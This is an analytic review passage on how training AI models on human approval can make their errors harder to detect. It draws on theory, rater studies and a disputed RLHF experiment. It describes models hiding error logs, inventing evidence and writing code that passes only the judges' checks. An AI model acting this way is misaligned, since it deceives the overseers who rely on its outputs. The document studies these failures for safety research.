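Raters sometimes miss errors because they can't see the evidence. An AI assistant that runs commands on a computer, for example, may leave the rater only a log file to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF in such cases. In its model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then maximises *J*obs, the average value the work appears to have, instead of *J*, the average value it really has.

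The overestimation error of a piece of work is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value, again with a minimum of zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference way of acting:

- Deceptive inflation is an increase in average overestimation together with an increase in *J*obs. The work looks better, and the rater overrates it more.
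- Overjustification is a decrease in average underestimation together with a decrease in *J*. The rater underrates the work less, but the work itself is worse, for instance because the assistant spent effort on showing what it did.

Their main theorem compares the behaviour that looks best to the rater with the behaviour that is best. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the best-looking behaviour is not truly the best, and that the truly best behaviour is not the best-looking. The best-looking behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

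*J*obs *− J = average overestimation − average underestimation*

Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises *J*obs and lowers *J*, so *J*obs − *J* increases. This can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The proof doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive anyone.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure. Training favours hiding the messages when the rater rarely suspects a hidden failure, and installing CUDA with normal logging when the rater is suspicious enough. In simulations with an artificial rater, the switch between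 these two behaviours came exactly where the theory predicted.

Suspicion has a drawback in their other example, where the assistant installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The normal log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. A longer log would confirm the success, but the rater prefers not to have to read it. A rater who doubts that an empty log means success teaches the assistant to produce the longer one anyway, which is overjustification. But if the rater is too willing to assume success, the assistant can learn to skip the installation.

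The link to detectability is clearest when each answer is either right or wrong, with a true value of 1 or 0, and the rater is certain of each verdict. Average overestimation is then the escape rate, and average underestimation is the share of all outputs that are right but rejected. The theorem therefore concerns escapes, which can increase because errors are more common, even if each error is as easy to detect as before. It also compares the trained model with the best possible model, not with the model before training. Approval training could lower a model's escape rate and still leave it higher than the best possible model's, as in the worked example.

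### How weak a signal approval can be

In all of these arguments, a rater's approval is taken to be a considered judgement that sometimes misses an error. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. They did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

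The written justifications suggest that the raters were less oblivious than one would think from the 91% figure. In 34.5% of the swaps, they argued from the content of the response they had originally chosen, without mentioning that a different one was on the screen. In 21%, they argued from the response that had replaced it, and in 35.5% their justifications were too vague to trace to either. They noticed the other 9% of swaps.

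The swap also came after the choice, so it would not have changed the label a developer collects. Participants could see only one response when they wrote their reasons, and ordinary rating work often requires no written reasons. The study is good evidence that people can defend a preference they never had, so a rater's explanation is poor proof of careful checking. The study is only indirect evidence that the original choices were careless. A more direct sign is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

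Unreliable labels can also be hard to spot in the reward model. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the training data and measured how often the resulting reward model picked the response that people had preferred. With 10% of the labels swapped, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping close calls did more damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins, the small model changed its preference in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped those with the widest margins. A pair is likely to be a close call when one answer is correct and the other has a hidden error.

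Random mistakes by raters would not alone favour hidden errors. If raters in the worked example gave the opposite of their intended verdict one time in six, every difference in reward would shrink by a third, which has the same effect as lowering 1/β from 3 to 2. The error rate would fall to 14% instead of 11%, and mean detection to 33% instead of 22%, so the noise would slow both the improvement and the loss of detectability. Persuasion requires raters to consistently favour convincing wrong answers, which Wu did not test.

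### When the argument fails

The case against training on approval is weakest when raters can see all the relevant evidence. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that, with full observation and unlimited comparisons, raters' choices determine the true value of every outcome up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour. The proof assumes raters prefer better outcomes more often, so it applies to people who can judge what they see. A rater with ten minutes to read a log of several thousand lines has access to all the evidence but may still miss the line that matters.

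Developers could also correct for what raters cannot see. When Lang and colleagues built the artificial rater's beliefs into the training, the assistant found the best behaviour in three of four test cases in which standard RLHF had failed. However, the researchers knew those beliefs exactly, and no developer has that knowledge of real people.

The argument also fails when being right is easier to learn than being persuasive. In the worked example, the rater always approves a correct answer, so even a hidden error receives slightly less reward, and enough training removes it. At 1/β = 30, the error rate is 0.7% and the escape rate is 0.6%. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward models they examined favoured the correction on most questions, and that choosing the highest-scoring reply on those questions made the model more truthful. They also showed that when a model almost never makes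 a given mistake, training has little to amplify.

Both conditions can fail on hard tasks. Suppose the starting model is right only 20% of the time, with 60% visible errors and 20% hidden ones. At 1/β = 3, the error rate falls from 80% to 49%, but the escape rate rises from 24% to 35% because much of the probability taken from visible errors goes to hidden ones. A rater who wrongly rejects good answers can have a similar effect. If the rater in the original example approved only 85% of correct answers, hidden errors would earn more reward than correct answers, and their share would grow from 10% to 14%.

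*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula applies when rewards come from automatic tests or proof checkers. If a proof checker rejects every wrong answer, all errors earn zero reward, so training reduces their frequency by the same factor. In the worked example, the error rate at 1/β = 3 would fall to 2.1% and the escape rate to 0.8%, while mean detection would stay at 63%.

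If tests replace the rater but miss some errors, training still selects among errors and leaves the ones the tests miss, which a person may or may not find easy to see. Shapira and colleagues regard a test that rewards bad answers as a specification mistake that a developer can fix by writing a better test. Even perfect tests would not rule out the capability route, because a model that learned only from proofs could still make fewer crude mistakes and a higher proportion of subtle ones.

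## A training experiment with human judges, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested the persuasion argument on people. They trained small language models on rewards meant to approximate human approval, then asked judges to assess answers from before and after the training. The judges approved far more of the wrong answers from after the training, although the models had become hardly more accurate. A reanalysis later found faults in the training code that undermine much of this result for one of the two tasks and less of it for the other.

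### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose one and wrote a short argument for it. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers beforehand. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

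Both models had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Llama-2-7B learned the reading task from 531 sample answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned the programming task from 2,148 reference solutions. These were the "before" models. Wen and colleagues then trained them further with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common RLHF algorithm, using one of three rewards:

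- For reading, a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind.
- Also for reading, a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.
- For programming, a pair of simple tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests.

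Wen and colleagues used no human ratings in the programming reward because they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. They instead ran a pilot to see how people check code, and found that judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, which is almost as high as the correlation between one judge and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

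Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write their own tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who were careless or cheated in a trial round, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued.

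The judges earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they never saw the same question twice. They used a five-step scale to rate their confidence that an answer was correct, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

### Comparing errors on the same questions

After training, judges might miss more of the model's errors because it now failed mainly on harder questions, even if its arguments were no better than before. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

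The researchers sampled 250 questions per dataset. On 200 of these, the two versions were either both right or both wrong, in equal numbers, so they shared about 100 failures. On the other 50, only one version was right. For overall accuracy and approval, the researchers reweighted the sample to reflect how often each case occurred.

The reading task has only two options, so two wrong answers to the same question must be the same answer, and only the argument for it can differ. A rise in false approvals there means that the same mistake has become more convincing, which is persuasion rather than selection. In the programming task, two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different bugs. Training may have replaced an obvious bug with a hidden one, so selection could account for some or all of a rise in false approvals.

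Shared failures are not a random sample of a model's errors, so multiplying this false approval rate by the overall error rate would not give a reliable escape rate.

### More approval, but not more accuracy

The table shows the results before and after training. The judges' error rate covers all outputs, so it includes correct answers that they rejected.

| Task and reward | False approval rate | Judges' error rate | Change in approval |
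|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The rises in the false approval rate are large but imprecise. With about 100 shared failures and one verdict on each, the margin of error would be roughly 13 percentage points either way. The same starting model had a false approval rate of 41.0% in one reading experiment and 46.7% in the other, which suggests how much the rate depends on the questions and verdicts used.

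The error rate rose for 71% of the judges in the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, 76% in the one with the general reward model and 90% in programming, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. If training made no difference, average increases this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time in each reading experiment and 4.9% of the time in programming, which had only ten judges.

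Accuracy barely moved. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to Xu's summary of the results. This makes it possible to work out how the escape rate changed across all the questions. Approved outputs are either correct answers that the judge accepted or escaped errors. The judges' mistakes are either correct answers that they rejected or, again, escaped errors. Adding the two together counts every correct answer once and every escaped error twice, so

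*escape rate = ½ × (approval rate + judges' error rate − accuracy)*

With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points and the judges' error rate by 7.4, while accuracy fell by 1.8. The escape rate therefore rose by about 9 points. If accuracy did not change in the other two experiments, the escape rate rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward model and about 14 points in programming.

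Most of the change seems to come from the judges getting worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than simply becoming readier to approve. If they had only become readier to approve, they would also have rejected noticeably fewer correct answers. The same figures show that wrongly rejected answers, as a share of all outputs, fell by only about 2 points with the general reward model, stayed about level in programming and rose by about 5 points with the task-specific reward model. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong on 58.5% of the reading answers, which is worse than random guessing.

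### What the time limit hides

Lower effort does not explain the extra misses either. The reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after training. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Lijo's model predicts that people who trust a persuasive AI model will check less. These judges, however, had a fixed task and a bonus for being right, so users who can stop whenever they like might miss more.

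Because of the time limit, the experiment also did not measure how long errors take to detect. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a whole passage, so the judges had to skim or search for the relevant part. If all judges use all the time available, their checking times cannot show that one model's errors take longer to find than another's. Even the programming judges were close to their limit of 600 seconds.

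Under the exponential model of checking, a miss rate of 41.0% after three minutes implies a κ of 3.4 minutes, and one of 65.1% implies 7.0 minutes. For programs, κ would rise from 7.4 to 12.6 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula counts every rejection as a discovered error, while a reader who guesses between two options rejects half of the wrong answers by chance. With an hour per passage, the judges might have caught nearly all the errors from both versions, or the gap might have remained. Testing the same errors at several time limits would distinguish these possibilities.

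### How the wrong answers changed

Wen and colleagues read the judges' comments to find out what had misled them. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but what the starting model invented was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The starting model also sometimes argued for one option and then drifted to defending the other, which exposed its error. The trained model argued more consistently for its choice, and its logical gaps were subtler.

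The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

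The model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named blocks that split a program into parts) and more tangled branching. Wen and colleagues measured both properties across the wrong programs, whereas much of the other evidence on how the answers changed consists of selected examples. Judges who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests, which were the kind of check the model had trained to pass.

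Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The best version of the probe did little better than chance on the model from the programming experiment. Software that catches deliberately planted flaws may therefore not help detect errors that arise from ordinary training.

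### A control trained on correctness

To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained the same kinds of models with a reward for true correctness. The reading model got a reward only if it picked the right option, and the programming model only if its program passed every test. Judges assessed the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Accuracy rose on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On programs, the judges became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that whether reinforcement learning makes errors more convincing depends on the reward.

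The reading control is less informative than the programming one because its reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not encourage better explanations. The judges often found the model's explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", which did not count as approval. The control did not test a reward for being both correct and clear, which might have made the right answers easier to recognise, or might have made the wrong ones more persuasive too.

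### Faults in the training code

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly.

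But the trained models each settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that picks the same letter whatever the question is arguing for an answer it did not base on the story.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to two gaps in the models' input. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. So the model could do little better than guess on most questions during training.

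The reward model was not given the story, so it could not check quotations or determine which option was right, but it could still favour arguments that sounded good. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without the story, so both reading experiments had this problem.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper by Wen and colleagues never mentioned these limits. An appendix table in that paper does omit the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which was given part of it, so readers could not have worked out from the table what each model was given.

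Training on approval is most likely to favour persuasion when there are gaps like these. A reward model that doesn't see the story cannot reward correct answers more than convincing wrong ones, unless the correct option happens to sound more plausible. A model that sees only a tenth of the story would often be unable to find the correct answer, even if that answer earned a higher reward.

The control trained on correctness slightly complicates this account, because its accuracy on the reading task rose. If it used the same shortened stories, then the stories or the wording of the options must have contained some useful information. The reward model's lack of access to the story may therefore have mattered as much as the model's own limited access.

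### Retraining with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering instead of afterwards. The new prompts described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, which would make it harder to earn a reward with invented evidence.

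They also ran an ablation, which removes one change to see what it contributed. It kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that wasn't given the story.

| Training run | Access to the story | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Llama 2, answer first | Model sees about a tenth, reward model sees none | about 52% → about 50% |
| Repaired: Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Both see all of it | 49% → 72% |
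| Ablation: Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Model sees about a tenth, reward model sees none | remained close to chance |

Full stories made a large difference to accuracy. Part of the gain may reflect better formatting, since some responses reached the length limit before stating an answer, and the model learned to avoid this during training. But guessing would score only 50%, so a score of 72% means the model had also learned to use the stories.

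The ablation makes the cause of the original result harder to identify. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. By that definition, it had already disappeared in the ablation, before anyone restored the full stories. So the missing information cannot be the whole explanation, although they write that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to it. The new model, the new prompts or both must have contributed, but the researchers did not test these changes separately. Their computing resources were limited, and each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors.

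They argue that the original result looks fragile whichever change removed the effect. If a newer model was enough, the effect may not generalise across models, and if better prompts were enough, it may not hold in slightly more realistic settings. But their definition of reward hacking depends on a drop in accuracy of about two points, which could be noise. If the reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, the model was getting better at something other than being right, possibly persuasion.

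Chandna and colleagues showed that a better-designed version of the training can greatly improve accuracy, but they ran no human study, so they did not show whether the remaining errors were easier or harder for people to spot. Even if they were harder to spot, the escape rate could still have fallen. Suppose judges approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before the repaired training, as they did in the original experiment. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, judges would have to approve 85% of the wrong answers afterward for as many errors to escape as before.

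### The original team's reply

The first version of the reanalysis included a reply from the original team, who said the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They described the experiment as a model organism, which in AI safety research means a model built to show a particular problem so that others can study it. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, because the rewards developers normally use are exploitable too.

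They defended the missing story by saying that it simulated real supervision, where a person with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading AI developers have enough.

The argument about supervision has some merit, because raters often judge work without seeing all the evidence, and the theory by Lang and colleagues concerns this case. But a rater with three minutes can look up a suspicious quotation, which this reward model could not do. The verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study of AI debates. The judges in that study also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that they had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

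The supervision argument does not justify shortening the story for the model itself. A weak supervisor might fail to reward the right answer, but the shortened story often kept the model from finding it. The model-organism description also does not fit well with the original paper, which calls its method "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with earlier studies that used rewards designed for exploitation. As the reply describes it, the experiment shows what can happen under poor supervision, which is a narrower claim than one about RLHF in general.

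### What survives for each task

For the reading task, the reanalysis does not challenge the human judgements. Judges who did not know which model they were reading approved the same wrong options more often when the trained model argued for them. This is good evidence that a reward for plausible arguments can produce arguments that mislead both people and the reward model, though it is a poor guide to how often this happens when a model can find the right answer and the reward can recognise it. The size of the effect is also weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because both gaps in the code would tend to increase it. The task-specific reward has the same faults, though Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the model with it.

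The programming result holds up better because the reward came from running the model's programs, so it contained some information about correctness. Chandna and colleagues found lesser problems with this part. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. They did not retrain this model, and wrote in the first version of their post that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

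The control is another reason to doubt that the length limit was the main cause. If the model trained on all the tests had the same limit, the limit alone cannot explain why judges assessed its programs well but assessed those of the model trained on two tests poorly.

The programming experiment still supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. It rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, chosen because they resembled the judges' checks, so the effect looks like selection for programs that pass such checks, perhaps with some loss of readability. The human evidence is also thinner, with ten judges and a p-value only just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

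A separate human study, *RLHS* (2025), found that people became less satisfied with an RLHF-trained model once they saw the outcomes of its advice. This fits the idea that approval at the time of rating can overstate quality, but the study did not measure how many errors people caught in a fixed time. A direct replication of the original experiment would have judges assess the reading model before and after the repaired training, on questions that both versions got wrong. If the false approval rate still rose, the original finding would no longer depend on the missing stories.

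## Comparing models and training stages with the same raters

Wen and colleagues compared two small models before and after one kind of training. Comparing many models requires raters who can judge thousands of answers under the same conditions, so Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters and checked their judgments against those of a small group of students. The raters caught a smaller share of wrong answers after a model was trained on preferences, and a far smaller share from the most accurate models. Whether more convincing explanations caused this is less clear, because accurate models make few errors to study and tend to make them on harder questions.

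### How the score works

Zhu and colleagues score the justification, the reasoning or explanation a model shows the user with its answer. A rater first judges each answer without its justification, and then a rater judges the same answer with it. They sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the first verdict was to accept or reject it. For each group, they calculate the share of second verdicts that are correct. Balanced verifiability, or v_bal, is the unweighted average of those four shares.

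Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. The table compares two raters who see the justifications. One approves everything, and the other reads with some care.

| Group | Answers | Correct verdicts, approves everything | Correct verdicts, careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, first accepted | 8 | 0 (0%) | 4 (50%) |
| Wrong, first rejected | 12 | 0 (0%) | 9 (75%) |
| Right, first rejected | 8 | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) |
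| Right, first accepted | 72 | 72 (100%) | 72 (100%) |
| **Accuracy** | 100 | 80% | 91% |
| **v_bal** | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The rater who approves everything judges 80% of the answers correctly but scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A rater who ignored the justifications and repeated the first verdicts would also score 0.5, despite being right 84% of the time. Raters therefore get no credit for what they could already tell from the answer alone.

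A v_bal score combines raters' accuracy on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't give the probability that they detect an error. A score of 0.75 could mean that raters accept every right answer and catch half of the wrong ones, or that they catch every wrong answer and reject half of the right ones. To estimate how many errors raters miss, an evaluator needs the results for the two wrong-answer groups and the size of each.

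### Do AI raters judge as people do?

The raters were three small models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They could reason briefly before the first verdict but had to give the second immediately. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because its verdicts best matched those of 19 undergraduates.

The students had all passed a test of mathematics and English. They judged whether answers to competition-level mathematics problems were correct. The answers came from a pool of 40, half of them correct. Each student saw eight answers with a justification and eight different ones without. They had at most four minutes to judge each answer and no calculator or scratch paper.

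The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is roughly nine percentage points, so the justifications may have helped slightly, hurt or made no difference. Justifications raised the accuracy of AI raters that had to respond immediately from 55.0% to 84.8%.

Zhu and colleagues compared the AI raters with the students using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. They regard the results, 0.48 without justifications and 0.50 with them, as high. However, two groups that are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. In this case, the groups' accuracy alone would have produced a kappa of about 0.47 without justifications and 0.43 with them. The study therefore shows that the AI raters were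 about as accurate as the students, but gives little evidence that they missed the same errors.

Other research suggests that people and AI models have trouble detecting some of the same errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both found a missing step in an argument harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented fact.

The students judged only mathematics, and the study did not test whether they would rank models or training stages as the AI raters did. The software timed their verdicts, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the times. Their study therefore can't show whether a justification shortens the time needed to find an error, which the detection cost measures.

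### What changes during training

Zhu and colleagues followed two openly available models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through four stages. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely without a separate reward model. The fourth stage is the released model. The preferences can come from AI systems or from people, so DPO is only a rough stand-in for training on human approval.

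The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The last three columns give the share of correct verdicts after raters saw the justification.

| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right answers (average of both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.91 |
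| DPO | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.93 |
| Released model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.94 |

Zhu and colleagues' detailed results show that v_bal improved modestly, rising by 0.05 to 0.13 from the base model to the released one for both model families on all four benchmarks with stage-by-stage results. They nevertheless describe it as stagnant compared with Tulu's accuracy, which rose by 56 percentage points.

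Nearly all of that gain came from right answers, which raters accepted more often as the models learned to explain their answers. For wrong answers, the average of the two groups changed by between −0.09 and +0.03. So the claim that training leaves verifiability unchanged is more accurate for wrong answers than for the overall score.

The step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO is the most relevant to training on approval. On GSM8K, the share of initially accepted wrong answers that raters caught after reading Tulu's justification fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent, which removes cues that could expose errors.

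That figure is weak evidence on its own. The paper reports results for the released Tulu model on GSM8K in three places, with scores of 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 for this same group of answers. The gap between the highest and lowest is about twice the fall attributed to DPO. Overall v_bal also varies, from 0.757 to 0.839.

The consistency of the pattern is better evidence. Two model families, four benchmarks and two groups of wrong answers give 16 comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and raters caught a smaller share of errors after DPO in 14 of them. Averaged over the two groups, the share fell by 0.02 to 0.08 for every combination of model family and benchmark. However, the comparisons are not independent, because they share questions and raters.

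Raters also accepted more of the right answers after DPO, and v_bal fell on GSM8K but rose for both models on the other three benchmarks. In signal detection terms, most of the change looks like a shift in bias towards approval, with little sign that raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Users could still have been better off after DPO, because Tulu made fewer errors. Its error rate on GSM8K fell from 34.1% to 17.8%. If its wrong answers had been split evenly between the two groups, raters would have missed 21% of its errors before DPO and 29% after, but the escape rate would still have fallen from 7.0% to 5.1%.

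These comparisons also do not isolate the effect of persuasion. Zhu and colleagues used all the errors at each stage, so the later errors come from a smaller and probably harder set of questions. Wen and colleagues instead compared errors on the same questions.

They also tested selection without further training. Each model wrote five answers to a question, and the researchers kept the one the model itself ranked most likely to be correct. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and lowered its v_bal by 0.050. For Tulu, accuracy rose by 8.8 points and v_bal barely changed. Selecting for likely correctness had no consistent effect on v_bal, although selecting for a rater's approval might.

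### Seven models compared

The same three raters then judged seven models on five benchmarks. The table lists the GSM8K results in order of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.723 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.764 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 0.506 | 0.768 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 0.071 | 0.500 |
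| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.263 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 0.223 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 0.157 | 0.355 |

The three least accurate models have the three highest scores, and nearly all of the gap comes from wrong answers. After reading DeepSeek-V3's justifications, raters accepted about 74% of the wrong answers they had first rejected and almost never rejected one they had first accepted.

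Zhu and colleagues report the same tendency on all five benchmarks, with clear exceptions. On MATH500, Llama4-Maverick had the highest v_bal of the seven models (0.833) with an accuracy of 90.3%, while Qwen3 had the lowest (0.516) with an accuracy of 98.0%. Qwen3 has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the three weaker models, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Strong models can also differ in how easy their errors are to detect. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined AI models' labels for classroom conversations and their explanations of those labels. Errors by GPT-5 and o3 were comparatively easy to identify from the explanations, while errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to tell from correct labels.

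On some benchmarks, the lower detection rate could outweigh the gain in accuracy. On MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, Grok-4 answered 71.6% of the questions correctly and OLMo2-7B answered 56.3% correctly. If each model's errors had been split evenly between the two wrong-answer groups, about 25% of Grok-4's answers would have been errors that the raters accepted, compared with 15% of OLMo2-7B's. On GSM8K, Qwen3 was wrong so rarely that accepted errors could not have exceeded 2.2% of its answers, however poorly the raters did.

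### Harder questions or more convincing errors?

A strong model's errors can be harder to detect on average simply because it makes them on harder questions. Suppose a rater catches 80% of errors on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, whichever model made them. If a weak model makes 20 errors on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, its errors have an average detection probability of 63%. If a strong model makes 2 errors on easy questions and 8 on hard ones, the average is 40%, even though its justifications are no more convincing than the weak model's.

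Grouping answers by the first verdict partly controls for this, because answers that raters misjudge without help are probably harder to check. But there are only two groups, and the strong model's questions may still be harder within each.

The earlier study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues reduces this concern by using matched problems, and AI checkers still caught far fewer of the stronger models' errors. The result also held for reasoning models, a 235-billion-parameter checker and differently worded instructions. A better checker helped, but GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models they were checking became stronger, because both missed more of the errors. These findings are better evidence than the v_bal comparison that the errors themselves change, but they cannot separate the effect of training on approval from that of greater ability.

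Few errors remain once a model is very accurate. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions per benchmark, so DeepSeek-V3's 98.5% accuracy on MATH500 would leave about three wrong answers to divide between two groups that determine half of the score.

Some of those errors may be correct answers that were graded as wrong. If the answer key is wrong, a rater who accepts a correct answer appears to have missed a mistake. Such cases make up a growing share of the apparent errors as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. The grading software for the knowledge questions also marked a response as wrong if it could not find a letter choice, so a correct answer in an unusual format would have the same effect. Matching the questions doesn't remove those with faulty keys, because every model would seem to get them wrong.

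The raters' instructions may also have lowered detection, because they allowed reasoning before the first verdict but not before the second. This difference may explain some of the raters' changes of mind about DeepSeek-V3's errors. In the comparison with the students, letting the AI raters reason about the justifications raised their accuracy from 84.8% to 90.8%. The procedure was the same for all seven models, but verdicts without reasoning could reduce detection more when an argument is long and coherent than when it is clumsy.

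#### What human supervisors missed

The best-known human evidence on difficulty comes from an older paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024). They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They also asked people, mostly non-experts, to mark the models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or to say they were unsure.

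The participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them, even though the models made more errors there. The researchers considered human checking safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where participants accepted few enough wrong answers. Both tasks are easy to verify. For example, anyone can check whether an anagram uses the right letters. The technology site Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers.

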